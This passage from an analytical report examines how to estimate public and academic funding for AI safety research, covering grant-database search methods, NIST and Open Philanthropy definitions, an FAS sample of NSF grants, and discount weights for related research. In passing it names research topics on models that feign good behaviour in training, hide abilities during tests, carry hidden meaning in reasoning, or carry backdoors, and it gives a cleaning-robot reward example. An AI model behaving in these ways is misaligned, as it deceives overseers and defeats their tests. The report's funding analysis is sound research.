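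A broad query is therefore better if someone is willing to read the results. Reading 600 abstracts at five minutes each would take 50 hours. The analyst could then add up the relevant grants directly instead of estimating precision, but would still need to estimate recall because the results don't include grants the query missed.

#### Two ways the correction goes wrong

Very large grants can distort the total because precision is the share of grants that are relevant, not the share of dollars. A search for "trustworthy AI" would probably find TRAILS, the institute for AI in law and society, which was set to receive about $4 million a year. Applying the rates above would add $2 million to the total, although hardly any of the institute's work is AI safety in the narrow sense. The solution is to read every grant above a certain size, include or exclude each one in full, and use the estimated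 rates only for the rest.

The set of known grants may also be unrepresentative. Applicants to safety programmes tend to use the field's vocabulary because the call for proposals used it, so a query finds their grants more easily than grants for work on the same problem from a general computer science scheme. If the query found only 40% of relevant grants overall, the total in the example would be $56 million. Any known grants missing from Dimensions should stay in the set so that the recall figure also accounts for gaps in the database.

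### What the databases miss

Some funders publish their grants without amounts, and a spreadsheet treats the blank cells as zero. Correcting for recall doesn't fix this. If 60 of the 600 grants had no amount and were otherwise typical, the total would be about 10% too low. The analyst can fill in the typical value of similar grants from the same funder, and should state how many amounts are estimates. Missing amounts are a particular problem for British doctoral projects, which Gateway to Research usually lists without a value because the money is in a separate training grant to the university.

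Much university research doesn't depend on a project grant. Some governments give universities a large part of their research money as block funding, which the universities divide up as they choose. Bode and colleagues point out that this money never appears in grant databases and that its share of research funding varies a lot between countries. In these databases, a country that relies on block funding will seem to spend less than one that relies on competitive grants, even if both support the same number of researchers.

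Grant records in the United States also leave out part of researchers' salaries. NSF normally pays no more than two months of a senior researcher's salary each year, and the university pays the rest. A professor at a state university who spends half the year on AI safety could cost the public far more than the grant record shows. Universities also support many doctoral students through teaching posts and departmental funds.

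#### Countries and secret work

Coverage varies between countries, and China is probably the most important gap for AI. Dimensions leaves out funders that don't publish their grants, don't allow commercial use of the data, or publish it in a form that software can't read. China's main science foundation publishes some project records, but its ministries and provincial governments disclose much less, so a total for China from any grant database is best treated as a minimum. Working back from articles wouldn't help much, because ETO leaves out those published only in Chinese. An English query would also miss records without an English abstract, whatever the country.

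These databases don't include classified research. The amounts could be large, since more than 30% of the DARPA grants in CSET's study were for AI, and the study covered only public grants. Defence agencies also pay for research through contracts, which a database of grants may not include. The OECD's method of sending code to funders could in principle reach confidential records, but none of the 13 funding streams in its study belonged to a defence agency.

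#### Cancelled grants

Most of these gaps make a total too low, but cancelled grants make it too high. Records of grants that NSF cancelled in 2025 may still show the original value. Databases normally store a grant's amount when the funder awards it, and Dimensions holds a copy that may be older than the funder's own record.

If NSF cancelled a three-year, $900,000 grant 18 months after it began in January 2024, spending would have been about $450,000. A count that spreads the original award evenly over three years would show $300,000 a year, which overstates 2025 by $150,000 and includes $300,000 for 2026 that the university never received. A count of new awards in 2024 could still include the full $900,000, because NSF did make the award, but that figure would be a poor measure of how much research took place.

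NSF's own record may show an earlier end date or a smaller amount. USAspending, the federal government's public record of its payments, uses negative entries for money that an agency takes back. Some cancelled grants resumed after court orders, so a list of cancellations from 2025 isn't enough to determine what a university received. The analyst needs to check each grant's current status, beginning with the largest grants.

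## Trustworthy AI and AI safety: which grants match

After a search finds a grant for trustworthy AI, someone has to decide whether a philanthropic donor would also accept it as AI safety. Two published lists help with this, one of what the US government means by trustworthy AI and one of what the largest donor wants to fund.

### The two lists

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing AI risks, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. NIST is revising the framework, so the list may change. The donor Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, described 21 areas of technical AI safety research in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months.

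| NIST's characteristic | Meaning | Closest areas in the donor's call | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Works as intended, including in unexpected conditions | Better ways to train models against hostile inputs; theory of why models cope well or badly with new cases | Partial |
| Safe | Doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Tests of systems that constrain and monitor AI; estimates of how often rare misbehaviour will occur | Partial |
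| Secure and resilient | Withstands attacks and unexpected events | Jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) | Large |
| Accountable and transparent | People can find out about the system and who made decisions about it | None in this call | Small |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how and why the system produced an output | Seven areas on making models' workings visible | Large |
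| Privacy-enhanced | Protects anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal information | None | None |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Doesn't discriminate or worsen existing inequalities | None | None |

Even where the lists overlap, the same word can mean different things. For NIST, interpretability concerns what an output means to the people who use or operate the system, such as why a program turned down a loan. The donor wants methods for reading a network's internal activity, so that people can predict, monitor or change its behaviour. NIST's closest term for that is explainability, which it defines as a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation. Projects on clearer explanations for loan applicants and on detecting deception inside a language model could both have "interpretable" in their titles, but the donor would want only the work on deception.

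Robustness also means different things to NIST and Open Philanthropy. NIST means the ability to keep performing well in varied circumstances, so a typical failure is a vision system that was trained on sunny roads and misreads a sign in the snow. Open Philanthropy is more worried about a model that skillfully does something its developers tried to prevent. One of its favourite topics is finding inputs that produce "competent, goal-directed behavior" of this sort.

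Several of the donor's areas have no counterpart in NIST's list. They concern models that behave well in training to pursue another goal later, models that hide their abilities during tests, and models whose written reasoning carries a hidden meaning. NIST recommends testing and monitoring to confirm that a system works as intended, but its seven characteristics don't cover a system that behaves differently when it is being tested.

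The lists differ most in the kind of AI they apply to. NIST's characteristics apply to any AI system, and the agency recommends borrowing safety practices from transport and healthcare. Open Philanthropy has in mind AI agents that approach human ability and, later, systems far beyond it. It told applicants that a project should either study large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or produce insights that could plausibly transfer to them. Most research on credit-scoring software would fail that test, even if it served NIST's aims well.

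Open Philanthropy's call shows what the largest donor was willing to pay for, so it is a better guide to the philanthropic totals than an abstract definition would be. It isn't a complete definition of AI safety, though. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list leaned towards subjects its staff knew well, and it ran separate calls for AI governance and for better tests of what models can do.

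### A sample of NSF computing grants

The best measure of how much public research fits the government's label comes from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington policy organisation. FAS studied grants from NSF's Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) in fiscal years 2018 to 2022.

FAS searched NSF's award database for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "computer vision", "natural language processing", "reinforcement learning" and some of their abbreviations. It chose broad terms to miss as few AI grants as possible, and got about 1,000 results a year, many of them not about AI. It randomly sampled 100 results from each year, or 500 of about 5,000 in total. Its researchers then read the titles and abstracts and sorted the grants by hand.

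FAS counted four of the categories as trustworthy AI: robustness and safety, interpretability, fairness, and privacy. A fifth, capabilities, covered projects that make AI better at some task, as well as shared resources such as university computing clusters. A sixth covered projects that apply existing AI to another field, such as climate science. FAS put everything else under "other" and left it out of the results. Some grants also received a secondary or tertiary category.

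| Category | Share of CISE's AI funding | Trend from 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% | None clear |
| Interpretability | About 2% | No substantial growth |
| Fairness | About 2% | None clear |
| Privacy | From 0.1% to about 5%, or from under 1% to over 6% | Rising, mostly from around 2020 |
| **All trustworthy AI** | **About 10% to 15%** | None clear |
| Projects with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI | About 18% over the whole period | – |

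Both sets of figures for privacy come from FAS. Its summary gives 0.1% and about 5%, and the body of the study gives the higher pair. The difference affects the ranking, because at over 6%, privacy was the largest of the four categories in 2022. FAS couldn't explain the growth.

#### How much a sample of 100 can show

FAS asks readers to treat its estimates cautiously, and sampling error is one reason to do so. The standard error of a share p in a random sample of n grants is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For a 2% category in a sample of 100, that is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100), or 1.4 percentage points, about 70% of the share itself.

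A 2% share means two grants in a sample of 100. If the true share were 2%, one sample in eight would contain no such grants. The table gives 95% confidence ranges, which are the true shares reasonably compatible with each result.

| Share found | Range from one year's 100 grants | Range from all 500 grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% to 7% | 1% to 3.7% |
| 6% | 2% to 13% | 4% to 8.5% |
| 12% | 6% to 20% | 9% to 15% |

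These ranges are too narrow. The samples included grants that had nothing to do with AI, so each year had fewer than 100 AI grants. If 60 remained, the standard error for a 2% category would be 1.8 points, and about three in ten samples would contain no grants from that category. FAS also measured shares of money instead of shares of grants, so one large award can change a result substantially. In a sample worth $50 million, a single $3 million grant is 6% of the total, as much as the whole robustness category.

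The five-year averages are therefore much more reliable than the yearly figures, and the evidence for trends is weak. A privacy share of 0.1% in a sample of this size probably comes from one small grant. If the sample contained one privacy grant in 2018 and six in 2022, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in eight. The evidence that the total stayed flat is no stronger, since the sample could easily have missed a real rise from 9% to 15%. If privacy did gain about five points while the total stayed flat, the other categories together must have lost about five.

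#### What abstracts leave out

FAS acknowledges that it may have missed aims that appear only in the full proposals, which NSF doesn't publish. It is just as easy to count a grant by mistake. An abstract about faster training may end with a promise of safe and trustworthy systems because its author knows the funder favors such promises.

Abstracts also don't show how a project divides its money. FAS based its main estimates on each grant's primary aim, so a project that spent 60% of its budget on performance and 40% on interpretability would add nothing to the interpretability share. The 18% figure includes such projects, but presumably their performance work too. If FAS sorted the grants correctly, the true share of money spent on trustworthy AI is between the two figures. FAS reports no check by a second reader, so the rate of sorting mistakes is unknown.

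### From shares to dollars

FAS put NSF's spending on AI research at nearly $800 million a year. At that level of spending, trustworthy AI would receive $80 million to $120 million, including about $48 million for robustness and about $16 million each for interpretability and fairness. Sampling error alone gives the robustness figure a range of about $33 million to $68 million. For 2022, privacy would get $40 million according to the study's summary and more than $48 million according to its body.

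FAS estimates that NSF's dedicated trustworthy AI programmes spent only about $20 million a year. If the sample is roughly right, at least three quarters of the money came from ordinary grants, which an analyst who counted only those programmes would miss.

But the dollar estimates apply shares from one directorate to the whole of NSF. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* also reports more than $800 million for AI-related activities in fiscal 2023. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of its fiscal 2026 budget request, shows a lower figure for fiscal 2024, $635.65 million, of which the computing directorate had $342.18 million (54%). The table shows how each base changes the estimates, in millions of dollars a year.

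| Base | Trustworthy AI (10% to 15%) | Robustness (6%) | Interpretability (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800m, all NSF's AI research by FAS's estimate | 80 to 120 | 48 | 16 |
| $636m, NSF's own total for fiscal 2024 | 64 to 95 | 38 | 13 |
| $342m, the computing directorate's part of that total | 34 to 51 | 21 | 7 |

Only the last row applies the shares to the directorate they came from, and even that row uses funding from a later year. The other directorates spend their AI money differently. The engineering directorate might well fund more robustness research than the computing one, since robots and power grids have to work reliably. The biology directorate probably uses AI mainly as a tool. NSF's total also includes $35 million from its education directorate, which FAS's search didn't cover.

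Extending the shares to the whole federal government would be worse. NSF's *AI Impacts* says the agency provides about a quarter of federal support for AI research at American universities, so the computing directorate may account for only about an eighth. Defence and health agencies provide much of the rest, and nobody has sorted their grants in this way.

The data are also out of date. Fiscal 2022 ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the sample contains almost nothing that researchers proposed in response to it. Since then, NSF has run Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and cancelled many grants. Newer official figures don't show how much goes to trustworthy AI or AI safety, because NSF divides its AI funding by directorate, not by subject. GovCIO Media lists trustworthy AI as one of four strands of NSF's AI work but gives no amount for any of them.

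Nobody appears to have repeated the FAS study for later years, though it would take little work. FAS published its search terms, its sorting rules, and the grants in its sample with the category it gave each one. At five minutes an abstract, a sample of 100 grants takes a little over eight hours to read. Sampling 300 grants a year instead of 100 would cut the sampling error by about 40%.

### Five hard cases

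The overall shares don't show how to classify a particular grant. The table lists five kinds of project that a search is likely to find and classifies each under both definitions. The classifications under the narrow definition are based mainly on Open Philanthropy's requirement that research study language models or plausibly transfer to them.

| Project | Trustworthy AI? | AI safety (narrow sense)? | Likely category in the FAS study |
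|---|---|---|---|
| Certified robustness for vehicles | Yes | Usually no | Robustness and safety |
| Differential privacy | Yes | No | Privacy |
| Bias audit of hiring software | Yes | No | Fairness or interpretability |
| Interpretability of language models, funded as general machine learning | Yes | Yes | Interpretability or capabilities |
| Verification of learned controllers | Yes | Depends on the project | Robustness and safety, if the search finds it |

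**Certified robustness** is a mathematical guarantee that a system gives the same answer for every input within a set distance of the original. For a car's camera, that could mean every version of an image in which no pixel changes by more than 1%. The guarantee serves NIST's aims of reliability and safety. It transfers poorly to language models, because it covers only small changes and someone trying to trick a chatbot can rewrite the whole request. An analyst should include a certified robustness project only if its abstract describes a method for more general systems.

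**Differential privacy.** This is a way to publish results from personal data, or to train a model on them, while limiting what anyone can learn about one individual. A method M meets the definition if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by at most about 10%. The closest of the donor's interests is robust unlearning, which means removing a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject such as virology. But that knowledge comes from thousands of documents, and differential privacy limits the influence of one record at a time. Even excellent privacy research may therefore do almost nothing about severe risks from advanced AI.

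A bias audit might test hiring software by comparing its scores for pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. This is fairness research, which McAleese and most others who count philanthropic funding leave out. But a similar project can end up in a category that sounds closer to AI safety. FAS's example of interpretability is a project to find which features of a CV make a ranking program score it highly. An analyst who dropped fairness grants but kept all interpretability grants would therefore still count some work on present-day hiring software.

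**Language models.** A computer scientist may get an ordinary machine-learning grant to find out how a language model stores facts or follows instructions. Philanthropic counts include this work when a donor pays for it, as Open Philanthropy did at Northeastern University, so it should also count when NSF pays. This is the only one of the five grants that clearly belongs in a narrow total, and it may be labelled neither "trustworthy AI" nor "AI safety". If the abstract emphasises better performance, FAS's rules would make capabilities its primary category and interpretability its secondary one, which would exclude it from the 2%.

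**Learned controllers** are neural networks that do jobs such as steering a drone or balancing a power grid, and researchers try to prove that the systems they control can't reach a dangerous state. One method is to find a function of the system's state that is negative wherever the system can start, positive in every dangerous state, and never increases as the system runs. If such a function exists, the system can never reach a dangerous state. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme started from the idea that proofs like these could one day govern much more powerful systems, so a project aimed at that goal belongs in a narrow total, but a proof about one small drone controller mostly doesn't. FAS's search could also miss a grant for this kind of work, since an engineer might write about "neural-network control" without using any of the search terms.

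A generous reader would include most machine-learning grants under the requirement that findings should transfer to language models, because almost any researcher in the field can argue that a method might transfer. It is better to require that the abstract name advanced or general-purpose systems, or describe a problem that arises mainly in them. This will leave out some relevant theory, but two readers are more likely to agree on which grants count.

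### When the labels change

Grant applicants use their funder's vocabulary, which follows government policy. A count of grants based on their wording can therefore rise or fall even when the research hasn't changed.

FAS notes that US federal AI research plans gave trustworthiness growing weight between 2016 and 2023, and that NSF wrote of advancing "the frontiers of trustworthy AI" in its fiscal 2024 request. The AI chapter of the fiscal 2026 request still lists explainability and robustness, but it doesn't use the word "trustworthy" or mention fairness or privacy. In NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the overview's passage on AI contains none of these terms. Despite the change in wording, NSF requested the same $655.23 million for AI in fiscal 2026 and 2027.

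A change of vocabulary can also accompany a real cut. The Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* reports that the share of NSF awards that used terms related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) fell from 34% in 2022 to 9% in 2025. The Free Beacon is a conservative news site that welcomed the fall, and the count comes from DeepAudit, a nonprofit that does research with AI. The policy behind the fall is clear, since NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request* web page describes the agency as "eliminating woke and weaponized grant programs".

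The DEI figures don't measure fairness research, because they cover all of NSF's subjects and many of the abstracts probably mentioned diversity only in connection with recruiting students. FAS left such statements out of its fairness category. The word count will have fallen partly because some researchers who study biased algorithms lost their grants, partly because others stopped applying, and partly because others carried on under headings such as "reliable evaluation".

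Suppose public funders spend $50 million on fairness research in each of two years. In the first year, 60% of the money goes to projects whose abstracts say "fairness" or "bias", so a search for those words finds $30 million. Applicants then become cautious about using those words, the share falls to 30%, and the same search finds $15 million. An analyst who corrects both results with the first year's recall of 60% will report that funding fell from $50 million to $25 million, although it didn't change. Anyone who compares years has to estimate recall separately for each one.

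A new application requirement can inflate the count of trustworthy AI grants. FAS suggested that NSF might ask every applicant for AI funding to explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI. If the answers appeared in the abstracts, a search for the phrase would return nearly every AI grant, and funding for trustworthy AI would seem to have grown enormously. Renaming an AI safety institute can similarly distort counts based on search terms.

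Reading abstracts under fixed rules avoids much of this problem, particularly if the readers don't know the year of each grant. Following the same researchers over time can also show whether their research changed or only its label. For example, a professor might stop mentioning fairness in her abstracts but keep publishing papers about biased hiring software.

### Which label to use

One argument for the broad label is that two analysts using it have a reasonable chance of reaching similar totals, because governments define trustworthy AI in published documents, write it into calls for proposals and report on it. The narrow label requires analysts to judge which future risks are severe and which present research will reduce them, and experts disagree about both.

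Supporters of the broad label can also argue that both research and researchers move between the two fields. Adversarial training, or training a model on inputs designed to make it fail, became established with image classifiers years before chatbots were common. Open Philanthropy now lists better alternatives to it among its favourite topics. It also says that many researchers have switched into safety and produced useful work, and it invites applicants who have barely thought about the subject. So a robotics grant that trains a student in verification may matter more to AI safety than one would guess from its abstract.

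The strongest reason to use the narrow label is that it keeps public and philanthropic totals comparable. The philanthropic totals already exclude privacy and fairness, so adding the broad public figure to them would apply different definitions to governments and donors. FAS's shares of $800 million put that figure at $80 million to $120 million a year, about as much as McAleese counted for the whole field in 2024. To use the broad label fairly, an analyst would also have to add foundation funding for work on algorithmic bias and data protection, which the AI safety counts exclude.

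The narrow label also suits most readers of these totals, who want to know whether research on severe risks is short of money. A large privacy budget doesn't help answer that. Some trustworthy AI research does transfer to severe risks, but so does much ordinary computer science, and a total that included everything with a possible benefit would be too broad to measure anything specific.

The narrow label is the better choice for a total that will appear beside the philanthropic counts, with the broad figure on a separate line. Programme names are a poor way to apply that label, because donors also use the government's term, "trustworthy AI". *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism website, describes a call from Schmidt Sciences for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced systems. The call offers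 up to $5 million or more per project, and a rule that excluded "trustworthy AI" by name would leave it out of the total.

Under the narrow label, a count from the NSF sample would start with only robustness and interpretability. Together they receive about 8% of the computing directorate's AI money, or $27 million in fiscal 2024, and a good part of that pays for projects like the vehicle certificates. The count would miss a few relevant grants, because FAS could have sorted a project on supervising more capable models under capabilities. The $27 million is still probably too high, and estimating by how much would require rereading the abstracts with language models in mind.

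## Counting related academic research at a discount

A yes-or-no rule gives no credit to a grant that is only partly relevant. A project on verifying drone controllers might lead to a method that safety researchers borrow, but an analyst using the narrow label would still leave it out. The alternative is to give each related grant a discount weight, the fraction of its value that counts as AI safety, and add up the results:

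total = D + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

D is the annual value of the grants that are clearly for AI safety, A₁ to Aₙ are the annual values of the related grants, and each weight w is between 0 and 1. The yes-or-no rule is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1.

Weights are easy to confuse with the precision correction for a database search. In the invented example, a search finds $75 million a year in grants, of which 30% is relevant, so $22.5 million counts in full. The discount applies only to the other $52.5 million, and a weight of 10% would add $5.25 million. An analyst who multiplied the whole $75 million by both percentages would get $2.25 million, a tenth of the value of the relevant grants alone.

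### The case for a large academic contribution

McAleese cites a 2020 Effective Altruism Forum post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, for the idea that academia contributes roughly as much to AI safety as the effective altruism movement does. Gavin Leech wrote the post while he was a doctoral student.

1. The movement's own safety field is tiny. Leech found 94 people who had posted on its main technical forum since late 2018, about 37 of them full-time, and a separate review that covered about 110 researchers who published in 2019.
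2. Academia is enormous by comparison. He put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at between 84,000 and 103,000.
3. Some work on making AI more capable also makes today's systems safer. If random noise can break a system, fixing it improves both safety and performance.
4. Some work on the safety of today's systems will help people control far more advanced ones. Leech's best example was research on seeing inside models, which 6 of 11 current proposals for aligning advanced AI relied on.
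5. The academic contribution therefore stays large even after a heavy discount.

To estimate how much academic AI work is relevant, Leech used the formula

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C is the share of AI work on capabilities, and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety. With invented values of 90% for C, 2% each for S and CS, and 10% for SL, the relevant share is 0.38%, or 342 people in a field of 90,000. Leech then assumed that a unit of this work was 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at advanced AI. That leaves the equivalent of 68 researchers, well over half of the 110 in the review. Doubling SL to 20% would raise the academic total to 137, more than the review's count.

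The argument is hard to dismiss because only a small fraction of academics need to do relevant work for academia to match the movement. At a weight of 20%, 550 academics, about 0.6% of the field, equal 110 dedicated researchers. Leech also tried to keep his estimate low by leaving out companies, every academic subject except computer science, and the best-known university safety centres, which he counted as part of the movement. He was confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in the numbers, and he warned readers not to trust the model's average results.

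His comparison can't be applied directly to funding, because he counted people, and the movement's side included the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. The donors' giving has also grown since 2020. If relevant university research is counted at 20%, universities would need to do about $1.6 billion of it a year to match even the lowest figure for Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving, $324 million. That is two and a half times what NSF spent on all its AI work in fiscal 2024.

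### McAleese's estimate in dollars

McAleese built his own model of academic funding for AI safety and estimated it at $220,000 to $64 million a year. The high estimate is about 290 times the low one, mainly because the low one counts only academics connected with effective altruism, while the high one adds everyone else's contribution. More data wouldn't narrow the range much unless McAleese first decided which of these to measure.

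McAleese's best guess was about $1 million, well below the range's geometric mean of $3.8 million. He chose a low number because he was "pretty sure" that donors such as Open Philanthropy already funded most of the academic safety groups he knew of. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley $11 million over five years. Including those groups under academia would count the donors' money twice, so he wanted to count only research the donors didn't fund, such as a government-funded doctorate on AI safety.

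That is a good reason to keep donor-funded groups out of the academic line, but it applies to groups that already describe their work as AI safety, and Leech's argument is about the thousands of researchers who don't. McAleese's $1 million is best read as a guess at how much unlabelled public money goes to plain AI safety work, with almost nothing added for related research.

Even on that reading, the $1 million guess looks low. McAleese mentions a 2022 UKRI scheme worth about $150 million, enough for at least 500 four-year doctoral places in AI. At roughly $75,000 per place per year, $1 million would pay for about 13 students for a year. If 3% of the students on that scheme alone, or at least 15, worked on AI safety, the guess would be too small.

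### Testing the premises

#### Where the weights come from

Leech's 80% discount was an assumption, which he set high for the sake of argument. Informed commenters on his post disagreed widely. One, Buck, thought the movement did about 70% of the work when weighted by value, and that the discount should be much bigger than 80%. If Leech's 20% weight makes the two sides equal, Buck's 70:30 split implies a weight of about 9%. Another commenter thought research might lose only 10% of its usefulness when the researcher doesn't have severe risks in mind, but wouldn't have been too surprised by a 98% loss. That range implies a weight anywhere from 2% to 90%.

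*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on AI risk*, from January 2023, shows how much uncertainty this discount adds. It combined three estimates of the number of technical safety researchers.

| Method | Average | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at organisations in a database | 196 | 76 to 536 | 7 |
| McAleese's lists, with small changes | 267 | 110 to 552 | 5 |
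| Leech's method, with adjusted academic shares | 580 | 125 to 1,848 | 15 |

The method that includes a share of academic computer science gives the highest average and by far the widest range. 80,000 Hours tried to leave all indirect work out of its final figure of about 400 people, including those working on policy.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that mainstream AI researchers try to improve average performance, while alignment researchers have to limit the worst case, including failures caused by an adversary or by the system itself. A method that raises a vision model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% may do nothing to prevent the failures that matter. This supports a heavy discount for most robustness grants but a lighter one for verification, because verification researchers do try to rule out every failure. However, verification needs a formal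 specification, and one of Leech's critics argued that nobody can yet write one for "doesn't manipulate us."

A weighted sum also assumes that one kind of research can make up for another. One commenter noted that safety may need both alignment and robustness, in which case a large surplus of robustness research wouldn't compensate for a shortage of alignment research. Leech himself noted that if short-term and long-term safety are separate problems, the right weight for most academic work is close to zero, and a sliding scale is the wrong method.

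#### Work that would have happened anyway

Another objection is that universities would have done the related research whether or not anyone worried about advanced AI. A commenter argued that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because many academics study animals. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that most problems get indirect help of this kind, so it should change AI safety's ranking only if AI safety gets more of it than other problems do. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where biomedical research as a whole has probably made more progress than the small field that studies ageing directly.

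80,000 Hours normally counts only direct effort on a problem and allows for indirect effort when it judges how much extra money would achieve. If most progress comes from indirect work, doubling the direct work won't double the rate of progress. An analyst can include indirect effort in both the total and the effort assumed to double, or in neither, but including it in only one distorts the result.

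Whether the objection matters depends on the purpose of the total. NSF's money paid for research whatever NSF's motives were, so a measure of how much relevant work exists should include it at some weight. A donor deciding where to give next cares more about gaps, and loosely related grants don't show that anyone has filled them. Leech doubted that his estimate should change the priority of AI safety, because the field would still be tiny next to spending on AI capabilities.

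The question of what would have happened anyway also applies to donors. Open Philanthropy's $5 million may have helped persuade NSF to run its safety programme, and if so, some of the public money resulted from a private gift. A donor could reasonably claim credit for that, but the public money should still be counted only once, under NSF.

#### Research that speeds up AI

Some related research may make the problem worse by making AI more capable sooner. One commenter argued that nearly all of the movement's research helps safety more than capabilities, while most academic research is neutral or does the reverse. A separate comment under Leech's post cited researcher Ben Garfinkel's example of safety and capability depending on the same work. Engineers who reward a cleaning robot only for removing dust may find that it throws out dusty valuables and rips open cushions. They can't sell the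 robot until they solve this alignment problem, so companies have a reason to work on alignment. Garfinkel sees this as good news, but the commenter warned that it could backfire if the methods worked only for weak systems and helped developers build stronger ones.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap between safety and capability in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They reduced each chat model's results on general-ability tests to a single capability score, then measured how closely its safety results followed that score. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%, and the researchers regarded anything below 40% as low. A developer could therefore raise an "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. The researchers also found it hard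 to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability, which suggests that reading abstracts is a poor way to set weights.

Newer evidence suggests that the overlap varies. In tests of AI agents, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that models with similar capability scores could differ in safety from one organisation to another. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation with capability averaged −0.14 for misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks. So safety research can aim at improvements that ordinary progress doesn't deliver, though a grant for better instruction-following may not fund work on them.

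A funding total should give zero weight to a grant that does more harm than good and leave the harm to a separate analysis. The grant deserves a negative weight in principle, but negative weights would turn the total into an estimate of net benefit, which readers could not compare with a donor's spending.

#### Relevance since language models

Leech correctly expected academia to do more safety work over time. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by written definitions. The definition of safety was close to the narrow one, covering work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Silva put robustness and explanation for narrower models in a separate category. Safety papers rose from about 35 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to about 1,290 in 2025 (6.4%).

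These papers aren't all academic, and conference proceedings don't show who paid for them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research moving from universities to better-funded AI companies and nonprofits, but *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* predicts that academic-style safety research will become less neglected. Both could be true if safety research is growing overall and growing fastest at companies.

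The growth doesn't necessarily justify a higher weight for related grants. A computer scientist who moves from image classifiers to detecting deception in language models is now doing AI safety work, so her grant counts in full. Continuing work on vehicle cameras may be no more relevant than before. An analyst should therefore set weights by subject and year, and move a grant into the direct count when its subject becomes AI safety.

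Silva draws a different conclusion from the same data. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities, and Silva treats the narrow definition as a decision about whose harm counts as a catastrophe. That is a fair warning against reading a weight as a measure of a grant's value. A fairness project with a weight of zero may do a great deal of good that a total for severe risks from advanced AI isn't meant to measure.

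### $100 million at three weights

The effect of this disagreement is easiest to see on a fixed sum, such as $100 million a year in related grants, which is near the middle of the range of estimates for NSF's trustworthy AI research.

| Weight | Related research treated as equal to $1 of direct safety research | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $1m |
| 10% | $10 | $10m |
| 50% | $2 | $50m |

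The lowest result equals McAleese's best guess for academia, and the highest is not far below his $64 million upper figure. People at both Leech's and Buck's ends of the debate could defend a 10% weight, but the replies to Leech's post would also support higher and lower weights. A 50% error in the $100 million would change each result by only 50%, while the choice of weight changes it fiftyfold.

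Using one weight also hides which research areas contribute most to the total. If the $100 million included $50 million for robustness at a weight of 5%, $20 million for interpretability at 30%, and $30 million for privacy and fairness at zero, the total would be $8.5 million. Interpretability would supply $6 million from a fifth of the money, so the analyst should read those grants first. Some of them will study language models and belong in the direct count, and the analyst should subtract them from the $100 million before applying any weight.

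A discounted sum depends heavily on the chosen weight, so it belongs on its own line, with the weight stated so that readers can substitute their own. If it were mixed into the main total, readers couldn't tell how much of that total depended on a judgment about the weight.

### Evidence that could fix a weight

Leech said his model would be far more useful if someone replaced the headcount with any measure of real progress. Citations are the easiest one to collect. An analyst could take a set of safety papers, find which of the papers they cite came from related grants, and compare the rate with that of direct safety grants:

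w = (citations from safety papers per $1 million of related grants) ÷ (citations from safety papers per $1 million of direct safety grants).

For example, if $20 million of direct grants led to papers with 4,000 such citations, the rate would be 200 citations per million dollars. If $100 million of related grants led to papers with 1,500, the rate would be 15 per million, and the related grants would get a weight of 15/200, or 7.5%.

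Citations can make outside research look either less or more useful to safety than it is. Safety researchers cite colleagues they know, so outside work can be undercounted. They also cite general tools, such as standard datasets and training methods, that every machine-learning paper cites. Checking how often ordinary machine-learning papers cite the same work would help correct for the tools. Research from a 2024 grant may also go uncited for years, and nothing corrects for that delay.

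Another option is to work backwards from results. Leech named a handful of academic ideas that alignment researchers had taken up, including adversarial training and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from behaviour. Buck pointed out that Leech had only nine examples from two decades of academic work, and thought two of the movement's results from 2019 alone were more significant. Leech answered that he had simply come across those nine by chance. A systematic list of such ideas and their funders would be better evidence than examples recalled from memory.

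Blind ratings would be quicker. Several judges, some from AI safety and some from mainstream computer science, would read the same abstracts without seeing the funder, year or programme. For each project, they would say how many dollars of its funding they would trade for a dollar of direct safety research. The sample should include some grants from known safety programmes, to check that judges give them a weight near 100%.

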